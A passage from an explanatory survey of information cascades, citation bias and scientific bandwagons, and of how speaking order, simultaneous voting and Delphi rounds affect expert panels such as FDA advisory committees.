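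If some specialists use a very accurate AI, the whole group eventually learns its forecast. Suppose the first specialist says yes and a long run of yeses follows, but the AI's forecast is unfavourable. An AI user knows that any earlier AI user would have said no, so the yeses must have come from people without the AI, nearly all of whom were copying the first specialist. She says no, and everyone else can infer the forecast from her answer. If the AI is right more than 84.5 percent of the time, its forecast outweighs two ordinary signals, and the group follows it from then on.

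The group is then wrong exactly as often as the AI. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the group errs 10 percent of the time, compared with 15.5 percent in the basic model. But the error rate is the same whether one specialist in twenty uses the AI or nearly all of them do, and the evidence of independent experts doesn't change it, however many there are.

When an AI's accuracy is between 70 and 84.5 percent, improving it can make the group less accurate. In Wang's example, where one person in ten uses the AI, the group's error rate jumps by 3.8 percentage points as the AI's accuracy passes 84.5 percent. At that level, independent specialists who learn the AI's forecast stop using their own signals. The AI's accuracy has to rise by another 3.8 points to make up for the loss.

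All AI users in the model receive the same forecast, which is an extreme case. Real users may ask different questions or consult competing systems. Wang leaves imperfectly correlated forecasts for future work.

### Telling the causes of agreement apart

A board that can do more than count votes has four useful tests. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Does the order of speaking matter? | Do confidential answers differ from public ones? | What reasons do people give? | What does modest contrary news do? |
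|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | No | No | The same study or source | Changes answers if the shared evidence was weak |
| Information cascade | Yes | No | Other people's conclusions | Can reverse the answer |
| Reputational herding | Yes | Yes | Arguments that fit the earlier answers | Little, unless it changes which answer looks competent |
| Concealed opinion | Only through who is willing to speak first | Yes | Different reasons in private | Changes private answers more than public ones |

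The board could test the effect of order by putting the question to several separate panels. If p is 0.7, five panels in cascades would still all reach the same answer 43 percent of the time, and ten panels would do so 19 percent of the time. Disagreement between similar panels is therefore good evidence that order mattered, but agreement between a few panels is only weak evidence that it did not.

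Confidential answers can't distinguish a cascade from a consensus based on ample evidence, since in both cases people believe what they say. The board should therefore also ask each specialist what her own evidence suggested before she heard the others. If the treatment is useless, about 70 percent of those who copied a yes will report unfavourable evidence, compared with about 30 percent if it works. Their replies reveal the independent signals that the cascade hid, provided people remember and report them accurately. Someone who has agreed with a consensus for years may no longer recall having doubted it.

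Asking experts for their reasons can reveal shared evidence. If ten specialists all cite the same trial, or the same AI forecast, an observer should count them as one source. Asking is less reliable for detecting reputational herding, because a clever expert can find respectable arguments for whatever her seniors have said.

Reputational herding and concealed opinion are the hardest to tell apart because both produce a gap between public and confidential answers. Announcing that a trial will soon settle the question should reduce reputational herding, but it does little to stop concealment by a specialist whose colleagues would resent her for being right. The same tests apply to opinion about AI risk (see "Public waves of alarm among AI researchers"), but no such trial is available there.

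## Citation cascades, bandwagons and early consensus in science

Scientists publish their data and cite the papers they rely on, so a patient reader can trace a claim back to the experiments behind it. Few readers have the time. A claim can therefore gain authority through a citation cascade, in which papers cite other papers that cite the claim, without adding new evidence.

### How a hypothesis became a fact

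Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the citations behind one claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that gradually weakens the muscles. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented the claim as likely or established, and it guided the search for treatments.

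In PubMed, the main index of medical research, Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, linked by 675 citations. Most of the experimental evidence came from ten of them. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of these came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. In 28 patients they found no affected fibres, and in the other seven they found five or fewer, although a biopsy typically contains thousands.

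By October 2007 the ten papers had received 214 citations. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of them, or about 50 each, and the six critical papers received 6 percent, or about two each. Greenberg calls this citation bias, the systematic ignoring of papers that conflict with a claim. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so authors seem to have avoided them because of their results rather than who wrote them. One of the two was never cited again by its own laboratory, whose members cited other experimental papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

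Amplification is the expansion of a belief without data. It happens when authors support a claim by citing reviews and other papers that contain no experiments on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data.

Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to the next, and found about 220,000 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because paths multiply. If ten new papers each cite three reviews, and each review cites four experiments, they create 120 new chains without any new data. Ninety-five percent of the paths ran through four reviews by a single research group, which is more revealing than the total. Many readers' knowledge of the evidence probably depended on what that group chose to mention.

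Greenberg uses the term "invention" for several ways of creating a fact through citation. One early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it to support the unqualified statement that the deposits come before other damage. In all, 27 papers made some version of this claim about timing, and nine of their 37 supporting citations led to papers that did not discuss timing. Authors also misrepresented findings. One of the critical papers had found none of the relevant proteins in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation.

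Greenberg found the same habits in grant proposals. He used freedom of information law to obtain nine successful proposals, and eight contained citation bias or invention. One justified its focus on beta amyloid by citing two papers as proof that the protein accumulates early. The first paper had only hypothesized this, and the second had called it likely, citing the first.

To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a literature in which everyone who made a supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities, as measured by a method that search engines use to rank web pages.

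Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade, but it fits the strict definition only loosely. No review mentioned the critical papers, and an author who never came across them had no contrary evidence to set aside. The information was lost when reviewers chose what to pass on. Greenberg also doubts that such beliefs are as fragile as the 1992 theory predicts, since medical claims can persist after other studies contradict them.

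The study measured belief in the claim and did not test whether it was true. It covered only one claim. Another specialist might have classified some citations differently, although a second investigator checked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with experimental data. Years later, researchers were still arguing about whether inflammation or degeneration came first. In *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) put inflammation first.

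### Thousands of claims at once

In *Microparadigms*, Rzhetsky, Iossifov and colleagues (2006) looked for dependence between published claims on a much larger scale. They used software to extract statements about whether particular molecules interact, ordered the statements about each pair by publication date, and estimated how strongly each one influenced the interpretation of later experiments. The collection contained 1.5 million statements from 150,000 articles, according to Ganguli's news report on the work, *Microparadigms in cell biology?*

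Scientists gave their own data at least ten times the weight of someone else's published finding, but the majority view still swayed them. If such weights simply added up, a lead of ten or more papers for the opposing view could cancel a scientist's own experiment, whereas in the basic model a lead of two is enough to override a private signal. Even so, the simulations suggested that a chain would be more likely to end at the right answer if earlier statements had less influence.

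About 95 percent of the statements reported that an interaction exists. Rzhetsky and colleagues inferred from their data that very likely either fewer than 5 percent or more than 90 percent of the published results were false. Agreement in the literature could not show which was true, so Rzhetsky proposed that an independent institution regularly repeat a sample of published experiments.

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene against a large set of experiments performed by robots. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen by chance about half the time.

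Among claims for which the robotic experiments showed a consistent effect, those that typically rested on one paper replicated about 60 percent of the time, 19 percent more often than chance would predict. Claims with about seven supporting papers replicated 45.5 percent more often than chance would predict. Agreement between papers was therefore some evidence that a claim would replicate, but part of the advantage existed before later papers had confirmed the claim. The first papers on claims that later won wide support already matched the robotic results 72 percent of the time, so researchers may have followed up the stronger results and dropped the weaker ones.

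The value of further papers depended on who wrote them. In a centralised community, a few people are authors on many of the papers about a claim. The odds that a claim replicated were about a third as high in the most centralised communities as in the least centralised. A claim with many supporting papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. Papers that shared authors agreed 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for papers that did not.

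One would expect this if repeated papers by the same people add little independent evidence. However, Danchev and colleagues' study was observational, and close-knit groups may work on effects that are harder to measure. The robots' results also contain errors.

### A bandwagon that misled nobody

Scientists can also converge on a way of working without agreeing that any particular claim is true. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, says a scientific bandwagon exists when large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach to a problem. Her example is the theory that cancer arises when certain normal genes turn into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes. The US National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects in 1983, at a cost of $5.5 million, and 648 in 1987, at a cost of $103.2 million.

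The theory came with tools that laboratories in other fields could adopt without years of trial and error, because by the early 1980s biologists had made copying and reading DNA routine. A researcher told Fujimura that the obvious next steps were to find the protein, copy its gene and read the sequence. He said the result might not solve the cancer problem but would give some information.

Each group had its own reason to join. Scientists who studied tumour viruses faced budget cuts and could move to the related genes in normal cells. The director of the National Cancer Institute could use oncogenes to defend nearly $1 billion of past spending on viruses and to interest Congress in future work. Young researchers needed publishable results within a few years, and one student recalled a professor's advice: "There's the funding, go for it." Companies sold standard materials to the growing market,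 which made it cheaper for the next laboratory to start. Fujimura concludes that by 1984 people were joining mainly because the bandwagon existed.

They benefited directly from doing what others did, and none of them had to set aside private evidence or hide an opinion. The number of laboratories working on oncogenes in 1984 was therefore evidence that the work was feasible and well funded, but only weak evidence that the theory was right. The theory did turn out to be important. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus won a Nobel Prize in 1989 for tracing viral oncogenes to normal cells, and several cancer drugs now block the proteins that oncogenes produce. But the bandwagon also drew support away from other research. The institute had already cut chemotherapy research by about 30 percent in six years, and nobody knows what the neglected approaches would have found.

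### When scientists learn more by communicating less

A community can abandon a good idea too early even if its members share all their evidence. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, showed this with a model borrowed from economics. Scientists choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Those who think the new method is better use it and report their results to the colleagues they are linked to. Everyone then updates by Bayes' rule. If everyone comes to think the new method is worse, nobody uses it, so no new evidence can correct them if they are wrong.

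Suppose that an old drug cures 50 percent of patients and a new one cures either 55 or 45 percent. Six doctors are each 70 percent confident that the new drug is better, so each gives it to ten patients. Five of them see five cures, which is no evidence either way. The sixth sees only two. A given doctor would see a result this bad about 3 percent of the time even if the new drug were better. Anyone who hears her result should lower their confidence from 70 to 41 percent.

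If all six doctors hear every result, they all stop using the new drug and never learn that it was better. If they sit in a ring and hear only their two neighbours, the unlucky doctor and her neighbours stop, but the other three carry on. When the drug is in fact better, the neighbours will tend to return to it after hearing those three doctors' results, and the unlucky doctor will tend to follow later. Agreement takes longer this way, and Zollman found a robust trade-off between how reliable a community is and how quickly it reaches agreement.

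Unlike in the theorems about who hears whom in a line of observers, the problem here is that people stop producing evidence. Both limited communication and stubbornness can keep people producing it. Zollman (2010) found that very strong initial opinions can protect a well-connected community of scientists from giving up too soon, but may lead a poorly connected one to disagree for far too long.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the numbers in the model and found that the benefit of less communication is not robust. It appears when the problem is hard because the two methods are nearly equal, each scientist collects little data, and the community is small. The example of the six doctors shows why. With ten patients each, the chance that the pooled results of the first round wrongly persuade them all to stop is about 8 percent.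 With a hundred patients each, it is about 0.4 percent, so isolation has little to prevent. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that advising scientists to communicate less would be a mistake.

Nobody knows how many real research questions are hard in this sense. The model does support the more modest policy of continuing to pay someone to test an idea after most people have given up on it. The majority can then go on sharing everything.

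### Dietary fat and heart disease

The advice to eat less fat may be the best-known alleged cascade in medicine. The journalist John Tierney argued in the *New York Times* in 2007 that it was one, drawing on Gary Taubes's book *Good Calories, Bad Calories*. In this account, the physiologist Ancel Keys became convinced in the 1950s that fatty diets cause heart disease. In 1957 a committee of the American Heart Association judged the evidence too weak to justify general advice. Less than four years later, a committee that included Keys and an ally advised people at high risk to change the fat they ate, though Taubes argues that the evidence had hardly improved. Doctors, journalists and a Senate committee then repeated the conclusion until it looked like settled science.

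Contrary evidence had trouble reaching people. In 1953, Keys published a graph in which deaths from heart disease rose steeply with fat consumption across six countries. Critics showed in 1957 that the relationship was much weaker across the 22 countries with data. A large Minnesota trial that ended in 1973 replaced saturated fat with vegetable oil, which lowered patients' cholesterol but not their death rate. Its main results did not appear in a journal until 1989.

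Historians of the period object that scientists disagreed openly and had broader evidence than this story suggests. Gerald Oppenheimer and Daniel Benrubi (2014) examined the Senate hearings of 1976 and 1977. They found that epidemiologists agreed enough for the senators to issue dietary goals, but that the meat industry used a public dispute about what counted as proof to get the goals softened. In 1980 a board of the National Academy of Sciences declined to advise healthy people to eat less fat. David Merritt Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) also reject the related story that sugar companies bought the consensus by paying Harvard researchers. They argue that the researchers had already reached their conclusions on other grounds.

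Nutrition researchers have added that critics often confuse the six-country graph with Keys's later Seven Countries Study, which followed nearly 13,000 men and linked heart disease to saturated fat, not to fat in general. By the early 1960s, feeding experiments had also shown that changing the type of fat in people's meals changed their cholesterol, and long-term studies had linked cholesterol to heart disease. These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement was stronger evidence than several papers of one kind would have been.

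Later trials support part of each account. In a trial of nearly 49,000 American women, a diet low in total fat did not significantly reduce heart disease over eight years. But a 2020 Cochrane review, which pooled clinical trials, found that cutting saturated fat for at least two years reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 17 percent, with little effect on deaths. The specialists' case against saturated fat therefore had independent support, but the simpler message that all fat is bad went beyond the evidence. A cascade seems a better explanation for how that message spread among people who had not read the studies.

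### Premature and justified consensus

A consensus is justified if the evidence, with each piece counted once, would persuade a competent person who did not know how many others believed it. It is premature if people stop looking for errors before the evidence is that strong, even if they later turn out to be right. The number of papers and the number of successful replications are both poor guides to whether a consensus is justified. In the simulations of *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, a result could be confirmed many times without the community converging on the truth.

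Repeated findings can share a flaw. Greenberg notes that the supportive papers on beta amyloid used chemicals that did not reliably distinguish it from the larger protein it comes from. A hundred laboratories using the same chemicals could all have reported the same mistake. Danchev and colleagues contrast this with Jean Perrin, who worked out the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance using several unrelated techniques, so one faulty technique could not have made all the results agree.

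Another sign of a justified consensus is that the field can usually explain contrary results, or at least cites them. In the beta amyloid literature, nobody answered the six critical papers. Critics of the advice on fat, by contrast, testified before the Senate and sat on national committees, so ignorance of the objections is a less plausible explanation for that consensus.

Waiting for every objection to be answered also has drawbacks, because doctors and governments often have to act before the evidence is complete. They can act on a conclusion that has a 75 percent probability of being true and still report that probability. In both disputes, much of the harm came from people who repeated a tentative conclusion without its qualifications.

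### Whether AI tools narrow science

Oncogene research grew partly because its tools made certain problems quick to solve, and AI could draw scientists towards convenient problems in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods, from early machine learning to language models.

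Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that similar ones lay close together, then measured how spread out a sample of papers was. Samples of AI papers were 4.63 percent less spread out than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to engage with one another. AI research was concentrated where data were plentiful, which would explain why it clusters on established problems.

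The 4.63 percent figure compares two groups of papers. It does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much, since AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total. The study also cannot establish that AI caused the difference. Most of the period it covers came before language models, and its findings for recent years are preliminary.

Language models could narrow what scientists read by recommending papers that are already widely cited. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models asked to produce reference lists strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious journals. If many authors relied on such lists, popular work would be cited even more, and the authors' bibliographies would no longer be independent.

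So far, however, the references in published papers suggest that authors who use language models cite more varied work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compares authors before and after they began using language models with authors who did not use them. Adopters became 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months newer and slightly less cited. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) finds longer and more varied reference lists in papers written with AI help, but notes that some of the extra references may have little to do with the argument.

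Some of this variety may come from the kind of person who adopts AI. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) finds that heavy users of AI writing tools work across more fields, but were already more exploratory than other scientists. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied 71,133 authors in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*. Those whose abstracts showed persistently fewer signs of AI than expected cited older work from fewer subfields and more often returned to sources they had used before.

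The effect probably also depends on what scientists use AI for. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, especially when scientists adapt the methods to their own field instead of importing them unchanged. These studies measure the age, popularity and variety of what scientists cite, or the novelty of what they write, but not whether they cite the evidence against their claims. Failure to cite such evidence was the problem in the beta amyloid literature.

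## Speaking order, anonymity and simultaneous answers in expert panels

A board that questions ten specialists can decide who speaks first, who hears whom, and whether anyone learns who gave which answer. These arrangements are easy to set up, and they can matter more than the quality of the specialists.

If a specialist with a precision of 0.71 speaks before colleagues with a precision of 0.70, the whole panel is limited to 71 percent accuracy, compared with 84.5 percent when all members are equally precise (see "The basic model of an information cascade"). The table shows how the result changes if she speaks later.

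| Her place in the line | Line settles on the right answer |
|---|---|
| First | 71.0% |
| Second | 81.2% |
| Third | 78.8% |
| Fourth | 83.1% |
| Fifth | 82.1% |
| Near the end of a long line | 84.5% |

If the slightly more accurate specialist speaks third, she matters only when the first two disagreed. Their answers then cancel, so she is in effect the first speaker and everyone after her copies her. She does less harm if she speaks second, because when she disagrees with the first specialist, the odds are so close to even that the third still uses his own signal.

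### Letting junior members speak first

Some old institutions dealt with this problem by asking the least senior people first. In capital cases the Sanhedrin began with the lesser judges, who sat on the side benches. The Talmud's reasoning was that nobody may speak against the chief judge, so the others had to give their opinions first. British courts-martial have long taken opinions in ascending order of rank. The US Supreme Court has used both orders. According to a 1992 reference work quoted in *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001), the justices discuss a case in descending order of seniority and used to vote afterwards in ascending order, until their opening comments came to serve as votes.

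Ottaviani and Sørensen asked whether having junior advisers speak first is the best order when each adviser wants to look well informed. In their model, advisers have independent signals and start from even odds, so they behave as they would in an ordinary cascade.

In one example, four specialists have precisions of 62.5, 64.3, 73.5 and 83.3 percent. The three juniors have favourable signals and the most senior has an unfavourable one. Someone who saw all four signals would put the odds that the treatment works at 5 to 3.

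If the specialists speak from junior to senior, the first two say yes and the odds rise to 3 to 1 in favor of the treatment. The third specialist's signal is too weak to outweigh that, so she would say yes whatever it was, and the board learns nothing from her answer. The senior specialist then says no, which leaves the odds at 5 to 3 against the treatment, and the board makes the wrong choice given the specialists' combined evidence.

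The board does better if the last two speakers swap places. After two yeses and the senior specialist's no, the odds are 5 to 3 against, close enough to even that a favourable signal from the remaining specialist tips them towards yes. Over all possible combinations of signals, the board reaches the right answer 85.3 percent of the time with this order. With the junior-first order it does so 83.3 percent of the time, the same as if it had asked the senior specialist alone.

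Senior-first also gives 83.3 percent here, since nobody is willing to contradict the best-informed speaker. A chair could start with the least informed person, skip anyone who would merely copy, and return to them at the end. That rule works in this example, but Ottaviani and Sørensen show that it fails in others. With five or more specialists of nearly equal ability, there may be no order that brings out all the useful evidence. If the first two speakers agree, together they outweigh each later speaker individually, even if all the later speakers have contrary signals.

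Having the junior expert speak first can also be worse when opinion already leans one way. Suppose everyone is initially 70 percent confident in a treatment, and the board consults a junior specialist with a precision of 65 percent and a senior one with 80 percent. If the junior speaks first, she says yes whatever her signal, so her evidence is lost. If the senior speaks first and says no, confidence drops to 37 percent. A favourable signal would then raise the junior's confidence to 52 percent, so her answer reveals her signal when it could change the decision. The thesis *Information aggregation and the order of speech* likewise finds that senior-first is generally better in a model with two experts, and that letting the experts choose when to speak is better still.

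To pick the best speaking order, a chair would have to know how good each member's evidence is, and rank is only a rough guide to that. Collecting the answers simultaneously removes the need to pick an order.

### How much simultaneous answers can add

Answering simultaneously helps larger panels more. If each member's private judgment has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority on a panel of three is right 78.4 percent of the time whether members answer in turn or together. Simultaneous answers raise the figure from 82 to 84 percent on a panel of five, and from 84 to 90 percent on a panel of ten. Small panels gain little because everyone has spoken before a cascade has gone far.

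Simultaneous answers can lose evidence too. In the example with the 70 percent starting point, the junior specialist says yes whichever signal she has if she must answer without hearing her colleague. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that a panel in this position might let a few members speak openly first, then vote simultaneously once opinion is close to even. It would be simpler to ask members what their evidence shows instead of what they recommend, but a specialist who wants to look competent has a reason to hide a signal that is probably wrong.

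### The change at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts on its hardest decisions about drugs and medical devices. Members usually discuss the evidence for a day and vote on specific questions. Until the summer of 2007, they voted aloud in turn and gave their reasons. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes the transcript of a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx. When the chairman called on a Dr. Katona to begin, Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

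The FDA's advisory committees switched to simultaneous voting on July 30, 2007, according to Urfalino and Costa's *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (2010). Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007) reported the proposed written policy that November, and the agency issued the final version in August 2008.

The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) cites Banerjee's 1992 paper and warns that earlier votes may sway later ones, perhaps subconsciously, especially in front of a passionate audience. It adds that comments made during a vote could change how later members interpret the question. It therefore recommends that members discuss the matter fully, vote simultaneously, and explain their votes afterwards.

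Votes became less lopsided after panels switched from sequential to simultaneous voting. Urfalino and Costa collected 38 panel votes from before the change, of which 17 were unanimous. Newham and Midjord analysed 10,466 individual votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014, and found that the share of questions with a unanimous result fell from 48 percent under sequential voting to 29 percent under simultaneous voting.

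To separate copying from shared evidence, Newham and Midjord used the simultaneous votes to estimate how often members agree without seeing one another's choices, and the exact order of the sequential votes to estimate how much earlier votes influenced later ones. They concluded that about half the members took earlier votes into account. In about 9 percent of sequential votes, or roughly one vote on a committee of eleven, members voted differently than they would have on their own evidence alone.

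Fifty-five percent of temporary members took earlier votes into account, compared with 38 percent of regular members. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, committees reached the right assessment more often when they voted simultaneously, and the advantage was larger when members' information was poor.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a more recent study of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016, suggests that the change reduced unanimity mainly by broadening the discussion before the vote. Members who expect to hear several votes before casting their own have less reason to question their colleagues beforehand. After the change, discussions covered more topics, members spoke for more equal lengths of time, and the share of questions they addressed to a colleague by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 percent. The broader discussions accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity,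 and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero.

The recommendations also seem to have improved. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 from the earlier period later left the market because of problems with safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of 145 from the later period. Committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they were not simply becoming stricter. But these counts are small, and the newer drugs had spent less time on the market for problems to emerge. Every committee also changed its procedure at once, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period.

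Simultaneous voting may not remove the influence of whoever speaks first in the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on an FDA panel for heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats put them late in the speaking order were more often in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted simultaneously. Perhaps the early speakers had already won over enough colleagues to form a majority.

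### Better individuals and a worse group

FDA committees rarely learn for certain whether they were right, whereas companies publish their earnings every quarter. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast those earnings. Users could look at everyone's forecasts before making their own. Those who looked made more accurate forecasts, but the average of all forecasts became less accurate.

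Seeing an earlier forecast can make later forecasts more accurate but the group's average less accurate. Suppose 16 people make independent forecasts with a typical error of 10 cents per share. Their errors partly cancel, so the average has a typical error of 2.5 cents. If the other 15 instead see the first person's forecast and give it half the weight, their typical error falls to about 7 cents. But the first person's error now affects every forecast and no longer cancels, so the typical error of the average rises to about 5.4 cents.

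People who look at others' forecasts may differ from people who don't, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen shares, randomly chosen users had to forecast before seeing the others' forecasts, and could revise immediately afterwards. In the pilot, which covered 13 shares, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten shares, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Estimize hid the consensus from forecasters from November 2015, and its consensus became more accurate over the following year. Da and Huang also found that the most influential users, whose forecasts others viewed most, were no more accurate than the rest.

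Experiments with two-answer quiz questions give a similar result. Frey and van de Rijt, in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (2021), had people in a laboratory answer one after another. Some groups could see how many earlier people had chosen each answer, and others could not. On questions that most people could answer correctly alone, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when people answered independently and in 160 of 200 when they saw the counts. Individuals nevertheless did better when they saw the counts.

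EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* reports that online groups of 100 eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions. On difficult questions, an early wrong majority remained after all 100 people had answered.

### Anonymous rounds and hidden averages

A panel can collect independent answers first and let its members learn from one another afterwards. The best-known procedure of this kind is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire without meeting. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, without names and often with the experts' reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. The process usually runs for two or more rounds.

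Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an early use of the Delphi method in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the last round, the highest answer was a little more than twice the lowest. Nobody could check the figure, so the convergence did not show that the experts had become more accurate.

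Experiments on questions with known answers are more informative, and Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed them in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of independent answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures. In an earlier, more critical review, Woudenberg (1991) attributed the consensus that Delphi produces to pressure to conform rather than real agreement.

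The feedback that the coordinator sends affects how panellists revise their forecasts. In another experiment, Rowe and Wright (1996) found that people who received colleagues' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. Someone who sees only the average can move towards it but cannot tell whether doing so would improve the forecast.

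The final round of a Delphi exercise can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose ten specialists, each with a probability p = 0.7 of being right, split 7 to 3 in the first round. The odds that the majority is right are about 30 to 1, so the three dissenters should all switch when they see the count. The second round is then unanimous, but the odds are still about 30 to 1. A reader who saw only the second round and assumed the ten answers were independent would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1. Panels should therefore publish the first round along with the last.

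Forecasting websites use a looser version of the same idea. On Metaculus, members of the public forecast events and can update their forecasts as often as they like. The site hides the combined forecast for a time after a new question opens, which makes early forecasters think for themselves but lets later ones learn from the crowd. The delay protects only the early forecasts, so an average taken months later may contain a lot of copying.

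### Reporting one's own impression separately

Experts who have already heard one another can still each give two answers, one based on their own evidence alone and one that takes account of what others think. Gregory Lewis's essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) distinguishes how things seem "by my lights" from what one believes all things considered. Some forecasters and researchers call the "by my lights" view an independent impression.

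After two yeses, a third specialist with an unfavourable signal would report a probability of 30 percent based on her own cases alone and 70 percent after taking the earlier answers into account. If everyone who speaks after her does the same, the board can combine the estimates based on each specialist's own cases as independent evidence, and specialists can still learn from earlier speakers. In the basic model, this practice prevents all the harm that a cascade does.

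Experts may find it hard to separate their own impressions from the opinions they have heard. Once a doctor has heard three respected colleagues praise a treatment, she may remember her own patients as having done better than they did. Writing the impression down beforehand helps, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that committee members write a short summary of their position before any discussion. An expert who worries about looking foolish may also adjust her impression towards the majority view, so the practice works best among people who treat an unusual impression as useful information rather than a sign of incompetence.

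### When hearing others improves the group

Experiments have produced conflicting results on what happens when people answer alone and then revise after seeing other answers. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) describes an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, answered questions about geography and crime statistics five times each. When students saw the others' answers between rounds, the spread of answers shrank and the students became more confident, but the group's average did not become appreciably more accurate.

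Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found a more favourable result with 1,360 people in groups of 40. Each person made an estimate and revised it twice. In some groups, everyone had the same small number of neighbours and saw those neighbours' average estimate. The average estimates of these groups became more accurate because people whose first estimates were good changed them less than people whose first estimates were poor.

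Suppose the right answer is 100 and four people guess 90, 100, 110 and 180, an average of 120. If the first three keep their guesses and the fourth moves halfway to the average, the new average is 112.5. In other groups, everyone saw the answer of one central person. These groups moved towards that person's answer, which made them more accurate only when the right answer lay in the same direction.

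These results are compatible with those of Frey and van de Rijt because everyone in Becker and colleagues' experiment first answered independently, so an early mistake could not influence anyone's initial answer. The improvement also depends on accurate people being less willing to change their minds. That is plausible for trivia, where people often know whether they are guessing, but a panel forecasting something unprecedented may include confident members who have no more reason to be confident than the rest.

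### What independence costs

A ban on discussion would stop specialists from correcting one another. If ten specialists misread the same badly drawn chart, all ten will give the same wrong answer, even though a single remark might have corrected them. Frey and van de Rijt's experiments included some questions that most people got wrong. On these, the majority in groups of 100 was right 30 percent of the time when people saw earlier answers, compared with 9 percent when they answered alone. A few early correct answers may have led others to look at the problem again. The FDA's procedure largely avoids this problem by keeping the discussion and hiding only the votes.

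Another drawback of anonymity is that nobody can hold the experts to account. The FDA rejected secret ballots because it wanted each opinion to be clearly linked to the expert who gave it, and officials read out every member's vote after the count. Conflicts of interest gave the agency reason to want this. After a committee voted narrowly in favour of two controversial painkillers in 2005, journalists found that ten of its 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. Urfalino and Costa connect the preference for open voting to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in the 1790s that publicity holds voters to their duty, but that secrecy is better where openness would leave them exposed to pressure from particular interests. A panel can sometimes combine anonymity with accountability by hiding names from other members while the organiser keeps a record.

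No voting procedure can make up for shared sources. Suppose each specialist has a 50 percent chance of relying on one well-known trial, which has a 70 percent chance of being right, and otherwise relies on separate evidence of the same quality. If ten such specialists vote simultaneously, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if their evidence were fully independent. Enlarging the panel lowers accuracy towards 70 percent, because the trial then decides the outcome almost every time. Surveys face the same limit when respondents have spent years reading one another's work (see "Dismissal, deference and private opinion among AI researchers").

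### Which safeguard addresses which cause

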